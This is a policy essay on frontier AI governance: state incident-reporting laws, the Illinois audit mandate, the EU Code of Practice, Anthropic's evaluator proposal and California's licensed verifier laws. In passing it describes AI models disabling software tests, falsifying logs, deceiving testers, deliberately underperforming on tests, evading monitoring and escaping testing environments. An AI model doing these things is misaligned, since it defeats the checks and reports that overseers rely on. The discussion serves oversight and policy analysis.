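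The deception clause in the state laws comes closest to this, since it requires no injury. But a company has to judge whether the model's behavior "materially increased catastrophic risk," which is harder than a mechanic's check for debris, and it has an incentive to conclude that the behavior didn't.

Larkspur's faulty update shows how much falls outside the definition. The model behaved badly by switching off a software test, but it did so openly and nobody was injured, so the company would not have to report it to the states. If the model had also falsified its log to hide what it had done, the deception clause might apply, but Larkspur could still decide that one falsified log on a routine coding job was little evidence of catastrophic risk. In Europe, the duty to report would depend on what the update did to customers. If it did no serious harm, there would be no serious incident, and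 the Code never requires a company to report a near miss alone. The authorities receive data on near misses only through follow-up reports on a separate serious incident, in which a company must include any patterns that may be connected with that incident.

A narrow definition does have advantages. Models make small mistakes constantly, and a state office that received a report of each one would soon stop reading them. A vague duty to report anything that might have led to disaster would also be hard to enforce. The turbine rule avoids both problems because it is limited to a specific event. An AI equivalent might cover any unauthorized copying of frontier model weights, or any case where a model disables its own monitoring outside a test.

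*Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) lists five criteria for judging an incident-reporting system: an official channel, a legal duty to report, formal arrangements for sharing information, published records of how authorities have handled specific incidents, and explicit coverage of near misses, hazardous situations or precursors of major risks. California has the channel and the duty, and its office can share reports with other authorities. Its coverage of near misses is partial at best, and its yearly aggregate may not count as a record of specific incidents.

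### What aviation adds to a duty to report

A pilot who nearly lands on the wrong runway may be the only person who knows why, and may keep quiet if reporting the mistake could end their career. To address this, the United States collects confidential reports through the Aviation Safety Reporting System. Bommasani and colleagues explain that NASA runs the system on behalf of the regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration, so people don't have to confess to the body that could punish them. They also note that aviation reporting offers limited immunity from enforcement to encourage voluntary reports.

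The investigator is also separate from the regulator. The NTSB looks for the cause of an accident and recommends changes, but it can't fine an airline. A regulator investigating an accident may focus on whether somebody broke a rule, and it has a conflict of interest if its own rules were at fault.

*Beyond Training* (2026), a paper on governing AI models in use, highlights Chatzipanagiotis's proposal to bring these principles into the EU's AI Act by separating reporting from liability and setting up independent investigation authorities. The paper adds that aviation regulators accept that some failures will happen and invest heavily in learning from each one.

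The AI laws contain little of this:

- **Confidentiality.** The state laws keep incident reports from the public, but prosecutors may see them. In Illinois every report goes straight to the Attorney General, who can sue the developer. New York's office must consider forwarding reports to its Attorney General.
- **Protection for those who report.** The reporting provisions in the three states give a company no immunity for what it reveals. A report to California might show, for instance, that the company broke its own framework, which SB 53 penalizes. Whistleblower rules in California and Illinois protect employees from their employer, which is a different matter. In Europe, act legal notes, the Commission says that a report is no admission of wrongdoing, but the firm doubts whether this will hold in practice.
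- **A separate investigator.** None of these laws creates one. The state offices review what developers send, while the European Code leaves it to companies to investigate their own incidents. The AI Office, which receives the results, is also the regulator.

The comparison with aviation has limits. Volunteers have built public databases of AI incidents on the aviation model, but *From Incidents to Insights* points out that these databases mix events from many industries and have no investigators. *Beyond Training* concludes that aviation, like finance and pharmaceuticals, offers only partial lessons. Immunity would also have a drawback, because a pilot who reports a mistake has usually gained little from it, while an AI developer may have saved months by skipping a safeguard. A sensible rule might protect honest reports of mistakes without excusing a company that knowingly took the risk.

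### Whether reports come too late

The main reason not to rely on incident reporting alone is that a report comes too late to help the people already harmed. If an AI system's first serious failure killed thousands, a duty to report it within 72 hours would be a poor substitute for a test that could have prevented it.

Supporters can reply that small failures usually come before serious ones. In aviation, the same weak part or confusing procedure tends to cause trouble on many flights before it causes a crash, which is why near misses are worth reporting. The same could be true of AI. A model that tends to get round its monitoring will probably do so on a trivial job before an important one, because it does far more trivial jobs.

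This reply is weaker where a person or model is trying to avoid detection. A model that could plan to deceive its developer might behave well until the stakes were high. A terrorist who used a model to design a pathogen might need only one success, though failed attempts could leave traces in the developer's logs. Aviation's record is little evidence about such cases, because engine parts don't conceal their defects.

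The best answer to the objection also depends on someone reporting small failures. The definitions in California, New York and Illinois law exclude most of these failures, so the answer supports a broader reporting duty than any of the three states has enacted.

Some catastrophes unfold slowly enough for a warning to help. If a model were spreading through hospital computers, for example, a warning within 24 hours might save lives. But the 24-hour duty applies only to a "critical safety incident" that poses an imminent risk, and loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes "death or bodily injury". Read literally, the state laws wouldn't require the developer to warn anyone until the first patient had been hurt, unless the model had also deceived the developer in a way the deception clause covers.

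## The case for compulsory outside assessment

Supporters of compulsory outside assessment want outsiders to examine AI companies before something goes wrong. Disclosure laws give the public a company's own account of itself, and incident-reporting laws require the company to tell the authorities only after something has gone wrong. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest argument for outside assessment. Anthropic, which had campaigned for transparency laws in 2025, took a similar position in June 2026.

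The supporters of audits and of disclosure overlap. Rishi Bommasani, who worked on the California report, and Dean Ball, who advised on the Carnegie one, are among the 48 people listed on *Frontier AI Auditing*, though a listed author need not agree with all of it. Several others work at METR or Apollo Research, which assess AI models, so part of the case for audits comes from people whose employers might be hired to do them.

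### Why publication can't settle the matter

Outsiders need to know how a safeguard works to judge whether it is effective, and attackers need the same information to break it. Developers therefore already withhold some details, such as how they think someone might use a model to make a biological weapon. Forcing them to publish everything would help attackers, but if the law allows redactions, as SB 53 does, readers lack the details they need to judge the safeguards.

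Publication also depends on readers being able to interpret the results. Larkspur's system card might report that its model solved 38 percent of the hacking exercises, but most readers wouldn't know to ask how many attempts the model had at each one. Larkspur allowed only one, which is part of why the figure is so low. Brundage and colleagues write that public documents rarely give the precise conditions of a test, or enough detail to show whether a company softened or withheld a bad result.

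They expect private information to become more important. Developers may keep their most dangerous systems in-house, where outsiders can't try them. Criminals and state actors already misuse AI, which gives companies a reason to publish less about their safeguards. When several models work together, outsiders can learn less from the final answer about how the system produced it. A more capable model might also deceive its testers or deliberately do badly on a test.

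A developer also has commercial reasons to be satisfied with its own work. Brundage and colleagues describe pressure on safety teams to narrow their tests or sign off early so a release can go ahead. They cite the Boeing 737 MAX disasters as a warning about letting manufacturers certify themselves. They also have some direct evidence that outside testing helps, since American and British government testers have found safety problems in unreleased models that the developers then fixed.

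Proponents' closest analogy for a compulsory outside assessor is the financial auditor, who reads a company's private books and publishes an opinion that investors can use without seeing the books. Outside assessment of AI would similarly move the public's trust from the developer to the auditor. Readers still couldn't see the confidential evidence, a problem Buck calls evidence-laundering. They would benefit only if the auditor had less reason than the developer to want a favourable result. Brundage and colleagues cite Enron and Wirecard as examples of what happens when auditors get most of their revenue from a few large clients. They propose a non-profit "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation.

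The argument so far supports audits, but a company could commission one voluntarily. The case for compulsion rests on competition. A careful developer that pays for an audit may lose ground to a rival that makes the same safety claims without one, and the companies that most need an audit may be the most likely to decline it. Brundage and colleagues want wide participation for much the same reasons, but they propose to raise demand for audits through government purchasing and insurance. None of their eight recommended next steps is a law requiring every frontier developer to undergo an audit.

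### Anthropic's change of position

In June 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for such a law in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He wrote that frontier models, like airplanes, should have to go through technical testing and auditing, and that the government should be able to block or reverse the release of models that fall short.

Amodei doesn't think the earlier position was a mistake. In 2023 and 2024, he writes, Anthropic could see that AI might one day help people make biological weapons or misbehave on its own, but not what form the danger would take or how best to test for it. A law written then could easily have created pointless paperwork and missed the real risks. Transparency was meant to supply the evidence for a better law, and he thinks that evidence has now arrived. His main example is Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which found thousands of severe software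 vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and browser, according to the company's summary of its proposals, *Policy on the AI Exponential*.

Supporters of disclosure had recommended roughly this sequence. However, Anthropic did not need a disclosure law to know what its own model could do, so the example is little help in judging whether such laws produce the evidence.

The *Advanced AI Framework* (Anthropic, 2026), published alongside the essay, proposes rules for developers of models trained with more than 10^25 operations if they also earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The compute threshold is a tenth of the one in the state laws. Each developer would have to publish a risk report at least every six months on four dangers: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated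 research that could make the other three worse. Each developer would also have to engage at least one qualified independent evaluator within six months of the law's enactment.

The evaluator would read the unredacted risk report and system cards, use the company's most capable models, and put questions to the company. It would then publish a review covering:

- whether the report contains adequate information;
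- whether its analysis is rigorous;
- whether the redactions were appropriate, and how much they matter;
- whether the evaluator disagrees with any key claim, above all about the level of risk.

Anthropic wants readers of the public report to reach a similar conclusion about risk to the one they would reach if they knew everything the developer knows. Evaluators would review the redactions because only someone who has seen both versions can judge whether that is the case. They would have to protect confidential information but could otherwise publish nearly anything, including complaints about how the developer treated them. If Larkspur claimed that its monitoring program would catch sabotage, an evaluator could tell the public that nobody had measured how often it succeeds.

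Anthropic acknowledges that "a mature independent evaluation ecosystem does not yet exist" and suggests public or pooled funding to help build one. It also worries about "evaluator shopping", in which developers choose the least demanding evaluator. To prevent this, it proposes that agencies rate evaluators and perhaps assign the best ones to developers at random.

Anthropic also has an interest here. METR had already reviewed Anthropic's report on sabotage risk, so a legal duty would subject competitors to a kind of scrutiny that Anthropic had accepted voluntarily. But the proposal would also let the government block Anthropic's own models. OpenAI had published a milder plan eight days earlier, under which the evaluator could not block a release, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). The institute adds that most of what OpenAI's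 plan depends on "has yet to be built".

### The four AI Assurance Levels

A legal duty to be audited means little until someone decides how thorough the audit must be. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). At each higher level, the auditor sees more and takes less on trust.

An AAL-1 audit examines one system over a few weeks or months. The auditor has black-box access to several versions of the model, plus extras such as the model's written reasoning and the ability to switch off filters that block dangerous requests. The company supplies written statements, an organization chart and a few internal documents, most of which the auditor accepts at face value. The auditor might conclude that three weeks of testing turned up no evidence that the system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks. The model could still have abilities that take more skill to draw out,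 and the company could have other models the auditor never heard about.

An AAL-2 audit takes months, and the auditor relies mainly on evidence gathered first-hand. Access is *gray-box*, between black-box and white-box. The auditor reads samples of the training and testing logs, interviews staff in several departments and checks how the company actually made its release decisions. The auditor also reruns some of the company's own tests and confirms that the model under audit is the one customers use. This can expose sloppy work, cherry-picked results, and gaps between policy and practice. But the auditor still has to assume that the samples are representative and that the company isn't trying to deceive anyone. Rerunning Larkspur's exercises would just give 38 percent again, so to find the 70 percent, the auditor would need the more extensive attacks on the model that AAL-2 also calls for.

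At AAL-3 the lead auditor stays for years, brings in specialist subcontractors, and has white-box access and the authority to examine any system or decision. Automated monitoring tracks changes to the models. The auditor also accounts for how the company uses its computing power, which should reveal any large secret training run. The auditor could then state that no undisclosed run exceeded an agreed size. The auditor still has to trust that the monitoring works and that nobody has tampered with the hardware supply chain, and readers have to trust that at least one auditor is honest and competent. Someone other than the company under audit has to pay for the work.

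AAL-4 is for a company that might cheat with great skill and resources. Several separately chosen teams inspect the company at short notice. Chips provide technical proof of what they are running, and auditors destroy samples of the hardware to look for tampering. Whistleblowers can earn bounties for reporting hidden computing. Brundage and colleagues take the standard from arms control and suggest that the United States and China might need it to check each other's compliance with shared safety rules. Even then, a company could escape detection by using an entirely new method of evasion or exploiting an unknown flaw in well-studied cryptography.

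| Level | Length | Rough cost | Readiness, as judged in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months | $300,000 to $600,000 | Achievable; early pilots done |
| AAL-2 | Months at least | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
| AAL-3 | Several years | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027, with investment |
| AAL-4 | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027, with investment |

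Brundage and colleagues want at least an AAL-1 audit for frontier AI in general, and they want the leading developers to reach AAL-2 soon. They count METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage report among the first AAL-1 audits. They call the cost figures very uncertain, but cost is a weak objection to either level for companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Neither level would reliably catch a company that lied carefully, so the audits they recommend for now would mainly protect the public from companies that are careless or too optimistic.

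### From SB 1047 to Illinois

Bills in California and New York had included audit requirements before Illinois passed its law. California's SB 1047 would have required developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2026, but Governor Newsom vetoed the bill. A summer 2025 draft of SB 53 called for annual audits from 2030, but legislators removed the requirement before the final vote. The audit clause in New York's RAISE Act was also removed.

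Illinois's SB 315 had been idle in the Senate since April 2025 when Senator Mary Edly-Allen filed the first of four floor amendments on May 11, 2026, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. The Senate passed the bill 52 to 5 on May 21, and the House passed it 110 to 0 six days later. Members were voting on the whole bill, so the totals don't measure support for audits, but the audit clause evidently didn't keep the bill from passing.

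Cooley describes the Act as a shift from transparency to verification, while Amodei lists it among the transparency laws that Anthropic supported. Each description fits part of the Act.

### What the Illinois auditor does

Under the enrolled text from the Illinois General Assembly, a large frontier developer must retain an auditor every year, starting on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after it first qualifies as one, whichever is later. The Act sets no deadline for finishing the audit, so the first reports may not appear until well after the requirement takes effect.

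The auditor must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices" and have demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting with people who have technical expertise in frontier model safety. No agency licenses auditors, so in practice the developer decides whether a candidate qualifies. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other. The developer may pay the auditor, but the payment and its amount may not depend on the result. These rules leave open whether an auditor hired on such terms can be independent.

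The auditor gets access to "all materials reasonably necessary" for the job, including unredacted versions of whatever the company published under the Act. The company may require the auditor to read them on its premises and may restrict note-taking and copying. The Act doesn't mention access to the model. An auditor could argue that the model is a necessary material, but checking whether a company ran the tests it promised mostly involves reading records.

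The audit covers compliance with one section of the Act, which deals with the framework, the transparency reports, the summaries of risk from internal use, and the ban on misleading statements. That section requires a developer to follow its own framework, so the auditor checks whether the developer has done so as well as whether its documents are in order. The duties to report incidents to the state and to protect whistleblowers are in other sections. An auditor would therefore check whether Larkspur had followed its framework's procedure for identifying incidents, but wouldn't have to check whether it had reported one within 72 hours.

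The auditor writes a report on whether the developer has "substantially complied". The report must describe and explain any material deviations and recommend improvements. It must also assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior staff in charge have real authority. It names the people who did the audit, discloses any conflicts of interest, and describes the method and the kinds of information they reviewed. The lead auditor signs the report.

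Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a high-level summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the Emergency Management Agency and the Attorney General. The developer makes the redactions on the same grounds as for its other documents. It must keep the full report for as long as a frontier model is deployed and for five years afterward.

If either office asks for the report, the Act again entitles it only to a redacted version, so the officials who enforce the law may see no more than the public does. But the Act exempts unredacted audit reports "in the possession of" the two offices from the public records law, which suggests that legislators expected the offices to receive some. The Attorney General could presumably demand the full text in a lawsuit.

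### Whether a bad audit has any legal effect

Suppose the auditor finds that Larkspur's engineers used a model for three months before running the tests its framework required. The report describes a material deviation and recommends a fix. Larkspur doesn't have to accept the recommendation, withdraw the model or delay the next one, and the penalty clause doesn't list a bad audit among the violations.

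The finding could still have legal consequences. The clause penalizes a large developer that fails to comply with its own framework, and the auditor has documented such a failure, so the Attorney General could sue. If Larkspur had publicly claimed to follow its framework, the report might also help show that it had misled people. In either case, someone has to decide to use the report as evidence.

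Some breaches may never reach the Attorney General this way. The penalty clause covers any failure to comply with the framework, but the auditor has to describe only "material deviations" and can find substantial compliance despite smaller ones. If the auditor thinks a breach is minor and leaves it out, nobody else outside the company may learn of it.

A developer could also skip the audit. The maximum penalty for a first offense is $1 million, about the low end of what Brundage and colleagues expect an AAL-2 audit to cost. A repeat offense could cost $3 million, and a missing report would look bad, but the fine alone gives a company with billions in revenue little reason to comply. A cheap audit might also satisfy the Act, which sets no minimum amount of work beyond requiring the auditor to follow accepted standards.

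Under Anthropic's proposal, a government agency could act if either the independent evaluation or the developer's own risk assessment found that the models posed a significant risk of catastrophe even with their safeguards. The remedies would include fines, a ban on releasing further models until the developer corrects the violation and, in extreme cases, restrictions on models already in use.

Anthropic also offers options to prevent abuse of this power, one of which would bar the agency from acting on its own assessment of risk. Under that option, the agency could still object that an evaluator was unqualified, had a conflict of interest or lacked time or access. But if a qualified evaluator and the developer both wrongly concluded that a model was safe, the agency could not block it for being dangerous, so the choice of evaluator would be extremely important.

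Congress could still make the Illinois audit irrelevant. Reuters' *Anthropic urges US not to block state AI laws* (2026) describes Anthropic's request that Congress leave state laws alone unless it passes a "rigorous" federal one. The Illinois Act already allows developers to comply with designated federal rules instead, provided those rules include independent audits of a developer's "assessment of catastrophic risks" and of its incident reporting. That condition is odd, because the Illinois audit covers incident reporting only indirectly and doesn't clearly require the auditor to judge the quality of a risk assessment.

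### The European duty to test the model

An Illinois auditor may never run the model. Under the EU's Code of Practice, by contrast, developers who sign agree to have independent external evaluators test it, in addition to their own testing, for each of the large-scale dangers that the Code calls systemic risks. The evaluators must have expertise in the risk concerned and experience in testing models, and must be able to keep information secure. The Code excuses a developer from this duty in two cases:

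- the model is similarly safe to, or safer than, a suitable reference model with regard to that risk;
- the developer has failed to appoint adequately qualified evaluators despite searching early, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, and promptly notifying the evaluators it identified.

The exception for similar models saves a developer from repeating expensive tests after every small change. Broadly, the new model must do no better on relevant benchmarks than the reference model, and must have no known difference that could foreseeably raise the risk. The developer makes this comparison itself but must justify it to the AI Office. A developer that can't find evaluators may also go ahead without them, but must take the added uncertainty into account when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. This second exception could matter a lot while qualified evaluators are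 scarce.

A bad result doesn't automatically stop a release in Europe either. The developer weighs it with the other evidence and decides whether the risk is acceptable, although the AI Office can challenge that decision.

| | Illinois audit | EU Code | Anthropic's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the outsider examines | Compliance with the Act's framework section and the company's own framework | The model | The company's risk report, with access to its models |
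| Question | Did the company do what it had to do? | What can the model do? | Is the company right about the risk? |
| Status | Law; starts in 2028 | Voluntary code under a binding Act | Proposal |
| After a bad result | Attorney General may sue over a breach | Developer must weigh the result | Agency could fine the developer or seek to block models |

### Testing the model or auditing the company

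Larkspur's hacking model would pass the Illinois audit, because the company followed its own poor rule. An evaluator under the European Code would be much more likely to find that the model was dangerous. This favors testing the model, but in other cases a test would miss the problem.

Brundage and colleagues use the term *abstraction error* for cases where an assessor is right about the part they examined but wrong about the company as a whole. A company may have a riskier model in-house than the one it submits for testing. It may loosen a filter or add a tool after the test. Components that are each safe may be dangerous in combination. A company whose public product is well defended may still guard its model weights poorly, and a thief could then run the model without safeguards. At least two frontier developers have already had AI research stolen.

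Larkspur's monitoring program covered only four fifths of the model's work. An auditor could have found the gap by comparing the program's records with the company's job logs, but not by questioning the model. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to examine the whole company, including its computing hardware and how it makes decisions. Neither the Illinois Act nor the Code's duty to use external evaluators requires an audit that broad.

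### What could go wrong with compulsion

Compulsory audits could mislead the public. In finance, people tend to believe that a clean audit rules out fraud, though auditors promise much less. Larkspur could publish a favorable Illinois report on the page where it sells its dangerous model, and many customers would mistake the report for a safety certificate. Publicly stating the assurance level and explaining plainly what the auditor took on trust would reduce this problem. The Act goes part of the way by requiring the report to describe the audit's method and the information reviewed.

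Audits also need good standards. Brundage and colleagues warn that audits could turn into box-ticking without meaningful safety standards to audit companies against. In Illinois the main standard is a framework that the company writes itself, so the audit has the same main weakness as disclosure. The audit is still useful because it makes it harder for a company to ignore its own promises, but it can't ensure that those promises are adequate.

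Brundage and colleagues would let auditors choose and revise their own methods, so the objection that testing is immature applies less to their audits than to tests fixed in law. But an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks as a company changes its systems, so they want findings to lapse automatically when the assumptions behind them no longer hold. The Illinois Act requires one audit a year and has no such rule. Larkspur could release several new models between reports.

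## The case for licensed but optional verifiers

Illinois will require large developers to be audited, but it lets each one judge who is competent to do the audit. In California, Governor Newsom signed two laws in September 2026 under which the state decides who is fit to assess an AI system, but developers don't have to hire anyone.

The non-profit Fathom sponsored the main bill, SB 813, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), an analysis for a July hearing. The bill's author, State Senator Jerry McNerney, said he wanted standards from outside experts and academics "who can nimbly adapt to evolving technology". AI safety groups supported the bill, and technology trade associations opposed it.

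A hospital choosing an AI system, an insurer pricing a policy and an investor considering a developer all want to know whether the system is safe, and might pay for a credible answer. But they can't easily tell a rigorous assessor from one who approves everything. If the state vets assessors, a favorable report is worth more, and careful developers have a reason to buy one. They may also want the report as evidence that they took care if they are sued. Customers, insurers and the risk of liability could then create the demand for assessments that Illinois creates by statute.

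Leaving the choice to developers also spares legislators from writing tests into law and lets assessors compete to devise better ones. It gives the supply of assessors time to grow, too. If verification becomes mandatory before there are enough qualified people, developers will face long queues or settle for poor audits. The EU's Code of Practice already excuses developers who search for an evaluator and can't find one.

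### A register and a designation

AB 1405, from Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, creates the lower of California's two tiers. From January 1, 2029, nobody in California may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering with the state's Government Operations Agency, according to a law firm's summary on Mondaq. An applicant lists the laws it audits against, its accreditations, its services and its standard procedure. A registered auditor must also:

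- decline an audit if a financial, business, employment or other interest would reasonably be expected to impair its objectivity;
- never evaluate its own earlier work;
- keep off the audit anyone who was materially responsible for its subject matter at the client within the previous 12 months;
- keep reports and supporting documents for at least ten years.

Under the 12-month rule, a head of testing who left Larkspur in January couldn't audit its tests that June, but could the following June. Each audit report must cover the scope, the results, the audit's limitations, remedies for any deficiencies, and whether the client followed its internal safety standards. The agency can investigate an auditor, remove it from the register and refer it to the Attorney General.

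A "covered AI audit" examines the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. Someone who only attacks a model to see what it can do probably isn't conducting one and may not have to register. But the law also covers AI systems other than frontier models. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405* (2025), an analysis of an early draft, discusses AI in health care, education and customer service.

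SB 813 creates the upper tier. The enacted text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), lets the agency designate an auditor as an independent verification organization (IVO) if the auditor has demonstrated expertise in assessing AI risks and in identifying metrics and methods for doing so. Applicants propose their own benchmarks and methods. The agency must consider whether an applicant has enough technical staff, how it manages conflicts of interest, and whether it is independent of the companies it assesses. An IVO may charge those companies market rates, but as in Illinois, the fee may not depend on the result. The agency must also write procedures for suspending or ending a designation for reasons such as misrepresentation or poor cybersecurity.

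Each IVO reports annually to the agency and the legislature, mainly on its own methods, governance and funding. The Act doesn't require it to tell them what it found at a particular developer, so the state might never learn, for example, that an IVO had discovered Larkspur's model could break into a company's network.

Neither law obliges a developer to be audited, and SB 813 says so explicitly.

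### How the reward for certification shrank

When legislators rewrote SB 813 as an AI bill in 2025, it offered developers a large reward for being assessed. The official digests collected in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) show how later versions reduced that reward.

| Version | Who designates verifiers | What verifiers do | Effect in a lawsuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| First AI draft, 2025 | Attorney General | Certify models and withdraw certificates | Certification is an affirmative defense |
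| Later 2025 draft | Attorney General | Same | Certification creates a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care |
| January 2026 | A new state commission | Carry out their own plans for reducing AI risks | Presumption dropped |
| June 2026 | A new state commission | Judge whether models substantially exceed minimum legal requirements | No provision |
| Enacted, September 2026 | Government Operations Agency | Assess risks, using methods they propose | An audit is relevant evidence but doesn't decide the case |

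Suppose criminals use Larkspur's model to shut down a hospital's computers, and an injured patient sues Larkspur. Under the first draft, Larkspur could have used its certificate as a defense even if the patient had shown that Larkspur was careless. Under the second, the court would have presumed that Larkspur took reasonable care unless the patient showed otherwise, perhaps by citing the outside evaluator's 70 percent. A patient suing for negligence has to prove carelessness anyway, so the presumption might have mattered mostly in close cases.

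In June the bill still required the commission to publish two standards for models, a "minimum compliance standard" based on state law and an "advanced safety standard" that reflected emerging best practice. The enacted law has neither the commission nor the standards. The agency will decide who may be an IVO, but not how safe a model should be. One IVO might object to a model that solves half of a set of hacking exercises while another accepts it, and Larkspur could hire the second. The agency could suspend a lax IVO, but only after discovering that it was lax.

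### What an audit is worth in court

Under SB 813, an audit brings a small legal benefit. If someone sues over harm from the development, modification or use of an AI system, the fact that an audit took place under a standard identified under the Act is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," the case. The official digest of the enacted law doesn't mention this benefit, while the summary on Mondaq tells companies that an audit may give them "some protection".

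A developer can therefore offer the audit as evidence, and the judge or jury decides how much weight to give it. A court would probably have considered such evidence anyway, so the clause may do little more than prevent disputes over the audit's relevance. The clause's exact meaning is unclear, according to the summary on Mondaq.

Under this wording, the audit doesn't have to be done by an IVO, as long as it followed an identified standard. The agency still has to identify one, so there may be no such standard for some time. The clause also refers to any audit that has been performed, whether or not the company did well, so the injured patient could presumably use a damning report against Larkspur. A company that expects bad results might be safer in court if it never commissioned an audit, which is the wrong incentive for a law meant to encourage audits.

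### Whether demand would appear

Some signs suggest that developers will want assessments without a mandate. The Los Angeles Times' *Newsom arrives in D.C. with an AI plan* (2026) reports that California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November 2026, alleging that it "misled and endangered the public" by developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards. More suits like this would make it more valuable for developers to have proof that they took care. The summary on Mondaq advises investors to ask whether a company has had a covered audit and what it found.

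Developers also sometimes cooperate with outsiders voluntarily. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI supported an investigation by METR with about $400,000 of free use of its models, according to The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026). But the investigation came after the damage, and OpenAI had an obvious reason to show that it was taking the attack seriously.

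In theory, market pressure could push even careless companies to seek verification. Once the safest developer has a good report from an IVO, customers may wonder whether the others are safe. The second-safest developer then has a reason to get a report too, and so on, until customers treat the lack of a report as a warning.

For this to work, customers have to notice and care. But if a criminal uses Larkspur's model to shut down a hospital's computers, the people harmed are the hospital's patients, not the customers who use the model to write code. And if Larkspur uses a model only in-house, the model has no customers. Liability covers harm to strangers better, and an insurer that expects to pay for such harm has reason to demand precautions. But a company can't pay out more than it has, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it too little reason to prevent a catastrophe that would bankrupt it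 many times over.

The riskiest developer can therefore decline to be assessed, as supporters of compulsory audits object. The optional system alone doesn't adequately address this objection for catastrophic risk, because designation can make a good audit more credible but doesn't require any company to get one.

BSA, a trade association for software companies, objects that California is regulating auditors before anyone has shown the need. The objection has some force because the state is building a register for a service that few companies are required to buy. According to the Assembly committee's July analysis, California had not enacted any of the independent auditing requirements proposed in earlier bills. Registration also takes time and money. AB 1405 treats licensed accountants as already meeting some of its independence and reporting rules, which could favor accounting firms over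 small specialist groups.

However, the rules on registered auditors are fairly mild, and demand may come from outside California. When the Illinois mandate begins in 2028, a developer that hires a California-designated IVO could easily show that its auditor is competent. Conflicts of interest are also easier to ban before an industry depends on them.

### Promises without licenses

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence relies even more on voluntary action than California does. California vets auditors but does not require anyone to use them. The Accord's signatories have promised to use auditors, but the agreement is not legally binding.

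Voluntary commitments are quick to make. Six companies can sign one in an afternoon, while SB 813 took more than a year to pass and its first deadlines were still more than a year away. Their weakness is that companies can break them. Newsom compared leaving regulation to the companies to "allowing the fox to guard the henhouse" in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026).

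A public promise can still have legal consequences. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal consumer-protection law, can act against companies that deceive their customers. If Larkspur advertised that an outside auditor was checking its safety work but had never hired one, the FTC could argue that the claim was deceptive. The case would be harder to make if the promise was vague, if customers didn't care about it, or if Larkspur had openly withdrawn it.

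Even a successful case would only hold Larkspur to what it had said. If it had promised to hire an auditor and send the report to a board committee, it could do both, receive a terrible report and release the model anyway. The FTC might have no deception to act against unless Larkspur had also claimed the model was safe.

### Executive Order N-9-26 and the move toward compulsion

Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405 on September 9, 2026. Nine days later he issued Executive Order N-9-26, in which he sped up the implementation of both laws and asked whether they went far enough. The agency must now publish its requirements and criteria for IVOs by May 1, 2027, eight months before the deadline in SB 813, and complete key work on the auditor register by December 1, 2027, according to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight* (2026).

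The order also required state officials, working with outside experts, to recommend changes to the law by November 16. TheWrap's *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Signs Executive Order to Rein in AI* lists four ideas that they had to consider:

- placing IVOs inside frontier developers' labs to carry out regular audits and evaluations;
- having developers' frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments verified under standards that an IVO considers adequate;
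- creating a "kill switch" for frontier models, with an IVO regularly checking that it works;
- widening the definition of a critical safety incident to include loss of control, as in the attack on Hugging Face.

The order itself didn't require developers to do any of this. The resulting report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, came from the Government Operations Agency, which consulted the state's Office of Emergency Services and four experts: Jason Goldman, Gillian Hadfield, Alondra Nelson and Rob Reich. Newsom presented it in Washington on November 18.

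It recommends compulsory independent verification. The state would set baseline standards for safety, security and transparency, and developers would undergo outside testing during training, development and deployment. The governor's announcement applies the standards to "all AI companies", while UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* (2026) describes them as covering major developers of advanced models.

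Licensed IVOs would turn the state's standards into test procedures, assess models continuously and give regulators their unredacted findings. This would fill two gaps in SB 813, which sets no state standard for models and doesn't require anyone to tell the state what an assessment found. The state could revoke the license of an IVO that lost its independence or technical competence, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. The report also suggests that state officials might choose the assessor for each evaluation, so developers wouldn't hire their own.

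Other recommendations go beyond verification. Developers would have 48 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days under SB 53. Officials could order a shutdown if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control of a model. The order would take effect at once, but the developer could challenge it in court. The state could also limit the use of AI to design more powerful AI.

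The recommendation for compulsory verification came ten weeks after Newsom signed the optional system, before the state had designated a single IVO, so it can't have been based on evidence of whether insurance, liability and customers would create enough demand. The governor's announcement instead cites dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped testing environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms. If such incidents are becoming more serious, waiting several years to see whether a market develops is risky.

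Supporters of the optional laws can fairly reply that a mandate would need the licensing system these laws create. Someone has to write the criteria, process applications and remove bad auditors before the state can sensibly order developers to use good ones. A federal draft, the Great American AI Act, would combine licensing with a mandate by requiring developers to use licensed IVOs.

Anthropic's chief global affairs officer, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, welcomed the California report's attention to independent evaluation, but its recommendations have no legal force until the legislature acts on them. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra, who takes office in January, promised to work quickly to put "full incident reporting and real shutdown authority into law", CalMatters reports. His quoted pledge doesn't include compulsory verification, so California could enact shutdown authority first and leave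 verification optional for some time.

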